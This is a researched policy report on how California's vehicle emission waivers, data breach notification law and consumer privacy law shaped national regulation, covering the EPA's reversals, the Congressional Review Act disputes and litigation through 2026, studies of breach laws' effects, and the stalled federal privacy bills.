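| Targets under the 1970 act | 1975–76 | 0.41 g/mile | 3.4 g/mile | 0.4 g/mile |
| Federal limits after the 1977 changes | 1980–81 | 0.41 g/mile | 3.4 g/mile | 1.0 g/mile |
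| California limits adopted by 1989 | 1993 | 0.25 g/mile | 3.4 g/mile | 0.4 g/mile |
| Federal limits under the 1990 act | 1994 | 0.25 g/mile | 3.4 g/mile | 0.4 g/mile |

The new federal rule cut the limits on nitrogen oxides by 60% and hydrocarbons by roughly 40%, and left the carbon monoxide limit unchanged. Carmakers phased it in between the 1994 and 1996 models, about a year behind California. Congress had wanted the same nitrogen oxide limit for 1976, but it became the federal standard 18 model years later, by way of California's rules.

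Other rules also began in California and later became federal. In 1988, California required new cars to carry equipment that monitors their emission controls, two years before Congress required it nationally. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) finds that California has usually led the EPA in setting standards for cars and other light vehicles. The law explains part of that lead, since California may set its own standards only if they are at least as protective overall as the federal ones. Later federal adoption is better evidence that the state's experiments were useful, because Congress did not have to copy them.

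The arrangement is about as close as American law comes to Brandeis's idea of a state as a laboratory, and California quotes his dissent in its 2026 complaint. But Congress chose in advance which state would experiment and limited the others to copying that state's standards, a feature Brandeis's passage did not mention.

### Greenhouse gases and the meaning of "need"

In March 2008, the EPA refused California a waiver to limit greenhouse gases from cars, the first time it had refused a waiver outright. It reasoned that California did not need such limits to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", because climate change affects the whole country. Unlike smog, which collects over particular cities, carbon dioxide spreads around the world.

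The dispute was largely over the statute's test of whether the state needs "such State standards". The EPA had usually taken this phrase to mean California's program as a whole. On that reading, the state still needed its own program because it plainly still had exceptional smog, and it could include greenhouse gases in that program. In 2008 the EPA asked instead whether the state needed the greenhouse-gas limits in particular. Both readings fit the words reasonably well. The program-wide reading fits better with the 1977 amendment, under which protectiveness is judged across all the standards together. The narrower reading has the advantage of giving the EPA something to decide, since the program-wide reading will hardly ever justify a refusal on this ground while Los Angeles has smog.

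A new administration returned to the older reading and granted the waiver in July 2009. In 2013 the EPA granted another for Advanced Clean Cars I, which tightened limits on several pollutants and raised the number of zero-emission vehicles manufacturers had to sell. The first Trump administration withdrew the waiver's greenhouse-gas and zero-emission parts in 2019. It again relied on the narrower reading of "need", and also argued that federal fuel-economy law preempts state limits on carbon dioxide because a car's carbon dioxide emissions depend on how much fuel it burns. The Biden administration restored those parts of the waiver in March 2022.

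The waiver provision did not change during these 14 years, but the EPA reversed itself three times, each time after the presidency changed parties. Congress never passed the national climate statute that many people had expected the state rules to prompt, so greenhouse gas rules for cars depended on agency decisions that the next administration could undo.

### Congress disapproves three waivers

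In 2025 opponents of the waivers used the Congressional Review Act of 1996 to make a reversal last. The act lets Congress strike down a new federal agency rule by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. The agency may not then issue a rule in substantially the same form unless a later statute allows it. The act applies only to rules, and the period for using it begins only after the agency sends the rule to Congress.

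The EPA had always treated a waiver as an order, meaning a decision on one applicant's request. In February 2025 it relabeled three recent waivers as rules and sent them to Congress. The best-known waiver covered Advanced Clean Cars II, which required zero-emission vehicles and some plug-in hybrids to make up 35% of a manufacturer's new cars for the 2026 model year and all of them by 2035. The other two covered heavy-truck regulations, one requiring rising sales of zero-emission trucks and the other limiting nitrogen oxides from truck engines. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate Parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's procedure, both concluded that the Congressional Review Act did not cover the waivers. Congress voted to disapprove all three anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025.

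Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. By then they objected mainly to what one of the two standards required, rather than to the number of standards, which the law still limited to two. Oil refiners have also opposed the waivers because electric cars don't use gasoline, though a patchwork of standards hardly affects them.

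California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed. According to the docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, they claimed that the EPA had no power to relabel the waivers, that Congress used the act on something outside its scope, and that the result violated the separation of powers and the states' Tenth Amendment rights. The government replied that California had "lost a vote in Congress" and that this "does not violate the law," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025).

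At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam told the states that some of their claims face "a significant challenge" from an earlier appeals court ruling on the Congressional Review Act, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. He also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*. In July the appeals court ruled that three trade groups for carmakers and car dealers have a right to join the case, so the industry, which settled for separate federal and California standards in 1967, can now argue in court against an important part of California's.

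### The EPA's reversal on greenhouse gases

In February 2026, the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal greenhouse-gas limits on vehicles, which the EPA repealed at the same time. The agency now holds that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change. Environmental and health groups have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

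The repeal leaves it unclear whether federal law still preempts state limits on greenhouse gases from new cars. The 1967 clause bars any state standard "relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles, and its wording does not obviously depend on whether a federal limit exists for the gas in question. If the clause still covers greenhouse gases, federal law now prevents most states from limiting them while setting no limit of its own. California's waivers would then be the only way to limit greenhouse gases from new cars in the United States.

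### Six more waivers, and where the law stands

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers: the original greenhouse-gas waiver of 2009, the 2013 waiver for Advanced Clean Cars I, the 2022 decision that restored parts of it, and a 2024 waiver for lawnmowers, leaf blowers and other small engines. In July it added two more, for ocean-going ships in port and for harbor craft. The 2009 waiver was 17 years old, but the EPA argued that the time for review had never started because nobody had submitted the waiver to Congress.

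California sued over the first four. In its complaint, the state warns that if its waivers became rules, they would be exposed to a vote in Congress and California would also lose a protection that license holders have. An agency that wants to withdraw a license must normally first give the holder a chance to correct any problem.

Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal district court in Washington, sided with the state on September 2. The EPA had pointed to a section of the Congressional Review Act that shields actions "under this chapter" from judicial review. Howell replied that deciding whether something is a rule is a separate act, which courts can review. Otherwise an agency could call any permit or personnel decision a rule, send it to Congress, and escape judicial review. She also found the EPA's accounts of what it had done "irreconcilable", since it had told Congress that the waivers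 were rules and then argued in court that it had not reclassified them. Her order requires the EPA to withdraw or correct the reclassifications and give them no effect, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026).

The order is a preliminary injunction, so it rests on a finding that California will probably win. It does not bind Judge Gilliam, who is hearing the older suit. Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, explains in Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers* that Howell was restraining an agency before Congress had voted, whereas the older suit asks a court to undo something Congress has already done. Judges may well be more reluctant to do that.

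The administration appealed on September 15. By then Howell had also declared the July submissions improper, but the House was still preparing to vote on the ship and harbor-craft waivers (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). On November 4, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other senior Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the September 2 ruling, arguing that Howell had intruded on Congress's control of its own procedures. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time under its rules to vote on the four June waivers (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

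At that point the three disapprovals of 2025 remained in effect while the states' challenge continued, and California could not enforce its 2035 rule or the two truck rules. The injunction protected the four older waivers unless an appeals court lifted it. Congress had not amended the waiver provision, so California could still ask the EPA for new waivers.

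## Data breach notification: how fifty state laws accumulated

Congress prevented a patchwork of state car emission standards, but it has not prevented one for data breach notification. A data breach occurs when an organization loses people's personal information or a thief takes it. In September 2002 California passed the first state law requiring organizations to tell the people affected, and by 2018 every state had such a law. As of early December 2026, more than 24 years after California passed its law, Congress had still not passed a general one.

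### California's law of 2002

On April 5, 2002, hackers got into a state database at California's Teale Data Center that held the names, Social Security numbers and payroll deductions of about 265,000 state employees. The state discovered the breach on May 7 and sent letters to its employees on May 21. All 120 members of the legislature received one because they were on the state payroll.

Joseph Simitian, a first-term member of the Assembly, already had a bill that dealt with breaches. In a speech printed in Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009), he said he had planned only to make websites post a privacy policy and obey it. Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, he asked two privacy lawyers whether he should add anything. One suggested requiring notice of breaches, and the other thought this would at least give him something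 to give up later in negotiations. The bill passed the Assembly with 41 votes, the minimum needed.

After the payroll breach, Simitian and Senator Steve Peace, who chaired the Senate's privacy committee, put the notice requirement into two nearly identical bills. Some businesses objected. The Investment Company Institute's *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (2002), a letter on behalf of the mutual fund industry, argued that Peace's bill would "neither reduce nor prevent identity theft". The bill still passed the Assembly 78 to 0 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1386* (2002). Simitian thought it helped that every legislator had just been a victim of the breach. The bill also covered state agencies, which gave Republicans a chance to criticize the bureaucracy.

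Both bills became law, but people usually refer to Peace's, SB 1386. It took effect on July 1, 2003, and covers state agencies and anyone who does business in California and holds computerized personal information. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) sets these terms:

- Trigger: an unauthorized person has acquired a Californian's unencrypted personal information, or the organization reasonably believes so. It does not matter whether anyone is likely to misuse the information.
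- Data: a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state ID number, or a financial account or card number with any code needed to use it.
- Timing: "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", with no fixed number of days. Police can ask for a delay to protect an investigation.
- Method: a letter or an electronic notice. If notices would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people, the organization can use email, its website and statewide media instead.
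- Enforcement: injured customers can sue for damages, and a court can order a business to comply.

Several of these terms were concessions to industry, including the exemption for encrypted data. Encrypted data can be read only with the right key, so a thief can do little with it. The exemption spared firms from sending some pointless letters and gave them a reason to encrypt. The 2002 text did not address thefts of both the data and the key, but California later closed that gap, as the newer wording on Counsel Stack, a legal database, shows. In another concession, SB 1386 barred California's cities and counties from making their own breach rules, which spared businesses a patchwork of local rules even though the statute began a national one.

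### ChoicePoint and the rush to copy

ChoicePoint, a company in Georgia, sold personal information to insurers, landlords, government agencies and others. Criminals posing as small businesses opened accounts and used them to access people's records. ChoicePoint noticed signs of fraud in October 2004 and said an investigator had asked it to delay notices until January, according to Insurance Journal's *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft; Nigerian Perpetrator Sentenced to 16 Months* (2005). It then notified about 35,000 people, all in California, the only state whose law required notice.

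In February 2005, after the letters had become news, ChoicePoint announced that it would write to another 110,000 people elsewhere. It said it had just learned from investigators that the fraud was national, according to the Associated Press' *ChoicePoint Struck by ID Theft Crime Ring* (2005). But Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) reports that the company agreed to tell everyone only when the attorneys general of 19 states pressed it to.

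Even then, California's law shaped what people in other states learned. Claims Journal (2007) reports that ChoicePoint used it as a guide for the nationwide mailing. The company's total of 145,000 victims may have been too low, because it counted only records that the thieves had accessed after July 1, 2003, the day the law took effect. The ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case* cites a securities filing for this cutoff.

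Georgia legislators had a bill within days, and by early April, 26 states were considering one. Economists' standard account of the laws' first years is Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* They count 8 states where breach laws took effect in 2005, 19 in 2006 and 17 more by the end of 2009. That left Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi, New Mexico and South Dakota. Alabama and South Dakota were the last to pass laws, in 2018.

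Many states copied California's law. State laws generally define a breach in its words, as an unauthorized acquisition of data "that compromises the security, confidentiality, or integrity of personal information". States with more identity theft did not adopt sooner than others, which suggests that legislators were responding to national news and to each other more than to a local problem. They also could not have known whether the laws worked. Most states had already passed laws by 2008, when an early version of Romanosky and colleagues' study was ready, and that version found no statistically significant effect.

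Every state kept California's basic remedy, a letter sent after a breach, but the details changed. California added online account credentials to the list of protected data in 2013, according to the California Board of Psychology's *SB 46 (Corbett)* (2013). By 2009 nearly a dozen of the states that had copied California's law had specified what a breach letter must say, while many Californian letters confused their readers. California followed with its own content rules from 2012 and began requiring a copy for the state attorney general when a breach affects more than 500 residents, a change that Santa Clara County (2011) described to its residents. Regan (2009), in *Federal Security Breach Notifications*, finds that the California law also led Congress to treat notice as the natural response to a breach.

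### One breach, several laws

The law of the customer's home state applies, wherever the company or its computers are. A retailer in Oregon that loses the data of customers in California has to follow California's law for those customers. The duties can differ from state to state, as they do among California, Florida and Alabama.

| | California (2002, as amended) | Florida (2014 act) | Alabama (2018 act) |
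|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unauthorized acquisition of data | Unauthorized access to data, unless the firm consults law enforcement and finds financial harm unlikely | Unauthorized acquisition that is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm |
| Deadline for telling people | No fixed limit at first; 30 days from 2026 | 30 days | 45 days |
| Notice to the attorney general | More than 500 residents | 500 or more residents | More than 1,000 residents |
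| Private suits under the breach law | Yes | No | No |

Suppose a thief copies the names and Social Security numbers of 800 customers in each of three states: California, Florida and Alabama. The company must write to all 2,400 people and to the attorneys general of California and Florida, but not to Alabama's. Only the Californians can sue under their state's breach law. If police catch the thief within the hour and the company is confident that nobody has used the data, it must still write to the Californians. It can skip the letters to Floridians if it consults law enforcement and gives the state its written finding, and it doesn't have to write to the Alabamians.

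Working out the rules for fifty states takes lawyers and time, and mistakes can be expensive. In 2009 the maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida. But the rules seldom contradict each other. A company that writes to everyone within 30 days, whatever the risk of harm, meets the basic duty to customers in all three states. Massachusetts is an exception because it forbids firms to describe the nature of the breach in the letter, while California requires them to. A company can send Massachusetts residents a different letter, which is much cheaper than building a different engine.

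### Why the general federal bills failed

Industry quickly asked for a federal law. In May 2005 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, proposed one to head off what it called "an onerous regulatory environment" of state laws, and banks soon made a uniform law one of their priorities. Only California had a breach law in force at the start of that year, but bills were pending in half the states. Like carmakers in the 1960s, companies were seeking defensive preemption against state laws they had good reason to expect.

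Members of Congress introduced almost twenty breach bills in 2005 and 2006, and committees approved six of them. Regan attributes the failure to pass a law partly to procedure. Breaches affect every industry, so eight committees could claim jurisdiction. In 2006 the House Financial Services Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee each had a bill, and each replaced the text of the other's bill with its own. An attempt to reconcile the two bills failed.

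Disputes over jurisdiction explain Congress's failure to pass a breach notification law in 2006 better than they explain its failure over the next twenty years. The House passed a general bill, the Data Accountability and Trust Act, in December 2009, but the Senate never passed it. Other proposals failed in 2011 and 2014.

The more lasting obstacle was probably a disagreement about preemption and the harm threshold, which were hard to settle separately. In 2005 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, told senators that people should be notified if a breach creates "a significant risk of identity theft". Firms had a reasonable argument for such a threshold, since people who get too many letters may stop reading them. But by 2009 at least 25 states required notice whenever an unauthorized person had probably acquired the data. A federal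 law that set a harm threshold and overrode stricter state laws would have taken rights away from people in all those states. A federal minimum would have protected those rights but left companies with the varied state laws they had complained about. Each new state law without a harm threshold increased the number of people who would lose rights under the preemptive law that industry wanted.

Companies could also manage without a federal law. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, suggests that firms operating in several states followed the early laws nationwide, so later laws had little further effect. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, but ChoicePoint's mailing is a clear example. If most firms did the same, the fortieth state law cost them much less to comply with than the first few, and they had less reason to push for a federal replacement. By 2022, even the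 leading House bill on consumer privacy, which would have preempted many state privacy laws, expressly preserved state breach laws.

### Federal rules for single sectors

Congress and federal agencies found it easier to act on one sector at a time. In 2006 the Department of Veterans Affairs suffered a breach affecting 26.5 million veterans, and Congress passed a notification law for that department the same year. Several broader rules followed or were already under way:

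- Banks: regulators issued guidance in 2005, under a 1999 financial privacy statute, telling banks to notify customers if misuse of their data has occurred or is reasonably possible. Since 2022 banks have also had to report serious computer incidents to their regulator within 36 hours.
- Health records: the HITECH Act of February 2009 requires hospitals, insurers and others to notify patients. If a breach affects more than 500 people, they must also tell the Department of Health and Human Services and the media.
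- Listed companies: the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in July 2023 under which a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material.
- Critical infrastructure: a 2022 statute gives operators of systems such as power and water 72 hours to report a serious incident to the federal government. The duty depends on a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing one.

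None of these rules covers data breaches in general, so none ends the interval. Listed companies report breaches to investors and infrastructure operators report them to officials, which doesn't guarantee that customers are told. An ordinary retailer can hold millions of card numbers and fall outside both the bank and health rules. In 2007 the parent company of T.J. Maxx disclosed a breach of more than 47 million customer records.

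The HITECH Act is the closest federal equivalent of the state laws. Congress passed it as part of the 2009 economic stimulus package, a little over six years after SB 1386. It set minimum notification requirements for breaches of health data, which states could exceed, and let state attorneys general enforce them. Supporters of a general breach notification bill never managed to combine those terms with the uniformity that companies wanted.

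### What notification achieves

A breach notice could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who know a thief has their data can watch their accounts or freeze their credit, and firms that fear having to send notices may protect data better. Both effects depend on people responding to breaches, which they often don't do. In an FTC survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. Fewer than 10% of the people ChoicePoint notified took up its offer of free credit monitoring. One study found that companies' share prices fell 0.6% on the day they disclosed a privacy breach, and that the loss soon faded.

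Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, grouped by state and half-year. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare how complaints changed in states that had just adopted a law with how they changed elsewhere over the same period. They also controlled for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud, and laws on credit freezes and free credit reports. They estimated that a breach law reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. A prepublication version gave an estimate of 5.7%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%.

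There are reasons to doubt this estimate. When Romanosky and colleagues measured complaints per head instead of percentage changes, the effect shrank to about 4% and was only marginally significant. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. The complaints also covered identity theft of every kind, including stolen wallets, although the published abstract describes the result as a reduction in identity theft "caused by data breaches". If about a third of identity theft comes from breaches, as one survey suggested, a 6% fall in the total means that the laws prevented around a sixth of the thefts they could affect. That effect seems large, given that many people ignore the notification letters.

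The true effect might also be larger. People who receive a notification letter may become more likely to report a theft, which would hide some of the benefit. And if a company responds to California's law by notifying or protecting customers everywhere, people in states without a law also benefit, and a comparison between states does not capture that benefit.

Kesari's study covers a longer period, up to 2020, and looks at separate provisions. For each state that adopted a provision, it builds a comparison from a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft reports had followed a similar path beforehand. The basic duty to notify people reduced reports by about 5.6%, close to the earlier estimate. Reports fell by more where states added other duties:

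| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Covering encrypted data taken with its key | −11.5% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| A fixed deadline for notice | −9.3% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Private suits | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches with a low risk of harm | +4.9% |

The last figure is surprising because it supports the harm threshold that industry wanted. Kesari suggests that firms may invest in security to keep the risk low, because showing that it is low lets them avoid sending a damaging letter. But an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, with data to 2015, found the opposite for harm exemptions, deadlines and encryption rules. The evidence doesn't settle the argument over the threshold. Both studies rely on complaints, which capture only part of the crime, and some of Kesari's comparisons fit poorly before the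 laws took effect.

Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, are more pessimistic. They found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed their laws, and no later fall in misuse of the data. Breach counts are hard to interpret, because firms could keep breaches quiet until the laws made them report. The finding on misuse is harder to dismiss. After two decades and fifty statutes, whether these laws work is still "far from settled", as *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) puts it.

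Researchers disagree about what Congress should do. Greenwood and Vaaler suspect that inconsistent standards and poor publicity weaken the state laws, and think a national regime might do better. Kesari argues that a federal law repeating the basic duty to notify would add almost nothing, because every state already has one, and that barring states from going further could block the provisions that seem to work best. He recommends a federal minimum with stronger requirements, which states could exceed. That would do more for consumers than repeating the existing laws, but it would not give companies the single rule they have wanted since 2005.

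## Consumer privacy: California's 2018 law, its imitators and the federal bills

Consumer privacy laws govern how companies collect, use and sell personal data, whereas breach notification laws apply only after an organization has lost control of it. California passed the first comprehensive consumer privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in June 2018, and nearly half the states have since followed. A comprehensive law applies to most industries, unlike the older federal statutes for medical, school and bank records. Congress has considered three major bills for a national law since 2022 but passed none, so there is still no comprehensive federal law more than eight years after California passed the CCPA.

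### A law passed in a week

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, financed a privacy initiative for California's November 2018 ballot. It would have required large companies to disclose what information they collect about people and to stop selling it when people asked them to. Comcast, AT&T, Amazon and Google opposed the measure, but many observers expected voters to approve it, according to IIABCal's *Legislative Update* (2018), a newsletter for insurance agents.

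Both sides had reason to settle. California's legislature cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it, so the companies risked a strict statute that would be hard to soften. Mactaggart faced an expensive campaign that he might lose. He agreed to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed a substitute and the governor signed it by June 28, the last day for withdrawals.

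Legislators replaced the text of an existing bill, AB 375. They received the new version only a day before the deadline, Capitol Weekly reports, and passed it 69 to 0 in the Assembly and 36 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day. The unanimous votes are weak evidence of how many legislators wanted a privacy law, because anyone who disliked strict rules had good reason to prefer this bill to the initiative. The law firm Mintz's *California Leads Privacy Parade Again* (2018) called the text "hastily drafted (and often confusing)" and noted that legislators had delayed its start until January 2020 to leave time for corrections.

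The act gave Californians the right to find out what personal information a business had collected about them, to have it deleted, and to forbid its sale. The state attorney general enforced most of these rights. People could sue only over certain data breaches, and first had to give the business 30 days to fix the problem. Manatt's *California Governor Signs Sweeping New Privacy Legislation* gives the damages as $100 to $750 per incident, or actual losses if higher.

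Mactaggart and his allies accepted a law that would be easier to change in return for certainty that it would pass. The legislature could amend its own statute at any time, and it soon published a first set of technical amendments, according to *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Those amendments were mostly corrections, but a later legislature could have weakened the act by the same process.

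### The 2020 initiative

Mactaggart therefore went back to the ballot. In November 2020, about 56% of voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, which rewrote much of the CCPA. It gave consumers the right to correct inaccurate data and to limit how businesses use sensitive data, such as precise location. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes rules and enforces the law alongside the attorney general.

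Proposition 24 lets the legislature amend the law by an ordinary majority, but only in ways that further the law's purpose. The legislature can strengthen the law fairly easily, but a court could strike down an amendment that weakened it. Companies that want looser rules in California now have to persuade either the state's voters or Congress, so the 2020 vote probably made federal preemption more valuable to them.

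### Virginia's more acceptable version

Other states took up California's idea but mostly did not copy its text. In January 2021 a lawyer at Covington & Burling told a conference that California's act had influenced a bill in Washington State, which had influenced one in Virginia (Broadband Breakfast, 2021). Washington's bill failed repeatedly, largely because legislators could not agree on whether to let individuals sue companies for violations. Virginia did not allow such suits and passed its law in March 2021.

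| | California (as amended in 2020) | Virginia (as passed in 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Revenue above $25 million, adjusted for inflation; or data on 100,000 residents or households; or at least half of revenue from selling or sharing data | Data on 100,000 residents; or data on 25,000 residents and more than half of revenue from selling data |
| Employees' data | Covered | Not covered |
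| Opt-outs | Sale of data for money or anything else of value; sharing it for targeted advertising | Sale for money; targeted advertising; profiling used for major decisions |
| Sensitive data | People can limit its use | Businesses need consent first |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and a dedicated agency | Attorney general only, after 30 days to fix the violation |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $2,500, or $7,500 if intentional or involving a child, adjusted for inflation | $7,500 |
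| Private suits | Certain data breaches only | None |

A retailer with $40 million in revenue and data on 60,000 Californians and 60,000 Virginians must obey California's law but not Virginia's. If it grows to 120,000 customers in each state, both laws apply. If it then swaps customer lists with another firm without payment, Californians can forbid the swap because their state's law counts it as a sale. Virginia's law does not, though Virginians can still refuse targeted advertising based on the data.

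Virginia's law is stricter than California's on consent for sensitive data, and its basic penalty is higher. Businesses still found it more acceptable, mainly because it has a single enforcer, allows no private suits, and lets a company avoid a penalty by fixing a violation within a month.

That design became the template for other states. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that 21 of the 22 state laws then on the books had the "same core structure", according to LaCasse's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*; California's was the exception. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2019) argue in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* that California, more than Europe, has driven privacy law across the United States. Their argument convincingly explains why states began to legislate, but most of them then chose Virginia's terms.

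No state had passed a comprehensive privacy law for nearly two years when Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont did so in 2026. Their laws brought the total to 23 by November, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), an announcement from a technology trade group. The four laws take effect in 2027 and 2028. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, counts 24, probably because it includes Florida's law, which applies mainly to very large companies.

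The state laws are now diverging. Republican legislatures keep Virginia's structure but loosen it with broader exemptions and permanent periods for fixing violations, while Democratic ones add duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide*. This fits a wider pattern in which states tend to copy others run by the same party. Some states have gone further than California. Bloomberg Law's *States Leapfrog California on Privacy Law* (2026) reports that Maryland, Connecticut, Oregon and Virginia have banned sales of precise location data. Maryland and Connecticut have also barred businesses from using personal data to set individual prices.

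Commentators disagree about how much these differences burden companies. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, finds more similarities than differences. Goodloe argues, in effect, that the similarities are eroding, because states have already made about 30 amendments to the common structure. Delaware, for example, will lower its threshold for covering a company from data on 35,000 residents to data on 10,000 in January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*.

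### Three federal bills

| Bill | Sponsors | Effect on state laws | Private suits | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Both parties | Overrode most comprehensive laws, with listed exceptions | Yes, with limits | Passed a House committee 53 to 2; no floor vote |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Both parties | Overrode most comprehensive laws, with listed exceptions | Yes, with limits | The House committee canceled its vote |
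| SECURE Data Act (2026) | Republicans only | Overrides all state laws related to its provisions | No | House subcommittee hearing in June 2026 |

The 2022 bill came closest to passing. It would have limited the data companies could collect, given people rights over their data and, two years after taking effect, let them sue over violations. In return, companies would have had largely uniform national rules. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it in July 2022, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, declined to bring it to the floor. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, did not support it because she thought its enforcement was too weak.

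Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, tried again in 2024. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) calls the preemption in their bill very broad, while *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) stresses that the bill would have spared some state consumer-protection and civil-rights laws. In June 2024 the sponsors removed the bill's own civil-rights provisions and lost the support of advocacy groups as a result. House Republican leaders still objected to the bill, and the committee canceled its vote shortly before the session.

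In February 2025 the committee's new chairman, Brett Guthrie, set up a Republican working group, which spent the rest of the year collecting views. In April 2026 it produced the SECURE Data Act. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, describe it as the first major federal consumer privacy bill in years. The bill lets people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, and it requires consent for sensitive data. Its text draws on the Virginia and Kentucky laws, according to Roll Call's *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard* (2026). States therefore supplied Congress with a model, the one that business preferred.

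The SECURE Data Act would be looser than the Virginia law on some points. Companies would get 45 days to fix a violation before any enforcement, compared with 30 in Virginia. A company that followed an approved code of conduct would also be presumed to comply with the law. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the June hearing that the bill was "weaker than the weakest state law".

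The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee in April, and LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026), a bill-tracking record from August, still listed it as pending there. The bill had no Senate companion when the subcommittee held its hearing. In September a director at IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

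In August 2026, Congress was also considering a rewrite of financial privacy law that would give people stronger rights over their financial data, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There's a Catch* (2026). The rewrite would cover only one sector, so the country would still lack a general federal privacy law.

### Preemption and private suits

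All three bills ran into disputes over preemption and private suits. Companies want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, as they did for breach notification. Consumer advocates want people to be able to sue because they doubt that public enforcers will pursue individual complaints. Companies fear class actions, in which small sums per person add up to large totals. In 2021 Facebook settled one for $650 million under an Illinois law on facial and other biometric data.

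The sponsors of the 2022 bill tried to trade one demand for the other. Republicans accepted some private lawsuits, and Democrats accepted preemption of stronger state laws. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who then chaired the House committee, helped write that bill. In June 2026 he attacked the SECURE Data Act's preemption as "sweeping", but said he still hoped for a compromise like the one in 2022. He seems to object to overriding strong state laws without getting a strong federal one in return.

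Republican positions hardened after 2022. Ruth Whittaker of the think tank Third Way told Roll Call that private suits had become a "red line" for Republicans and that disagreement over them was part of why the earlier bills failed. Guthrie said the change came about because Republicans in 2026 no longer needed a Democratic president's signature, as they had in 2022 and 2024. They still needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, so a bill that gave Democrats so little was unlikely to become law.

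### Why California's members resist a ceiling

Members of Congress from states with no privacy law could tell voters that the 2022 bill would give them new rights, while a California member who supported it had to explain why the state should give up a law that its voters had approved only two years earlier. Pelosi said the federal bill did "not guarantee the same essential consumer protections as California's existing privacy laws", as quoted in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *The California Effect Seen Through Children's Online Privacy*.

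That objection was debatable as far as existing rights were concerned. The 2022 bill's limits on data collection were in some respects stricter than California's, and it would have allowed private suits over more than data breaches. But California would clearly have lost the power to tighten its own rules later. Nine state attorneys general made a broader version of this argument and asked Congress for a floor that would respect "more rigorous and protective state laws".

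The SECURE Data Act would take away more of Californians' existing protections. Pallone pointed out that they could no longer use a single request to delete their data from every data broker, meaning a company that trades in personal information (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). California gives companies 15 days to act on an opt-out, while the bill allows up to 90. From January 2027, the state will also require web browsers to offer a setting that sends every website an instruction not to sell the user's data (Venable, *State Quick Hits*, 2025). The bill as introduced has no equivalent requirement. According to Pallone, it would also override state breach notification laws, which the 2022 bill left in place.

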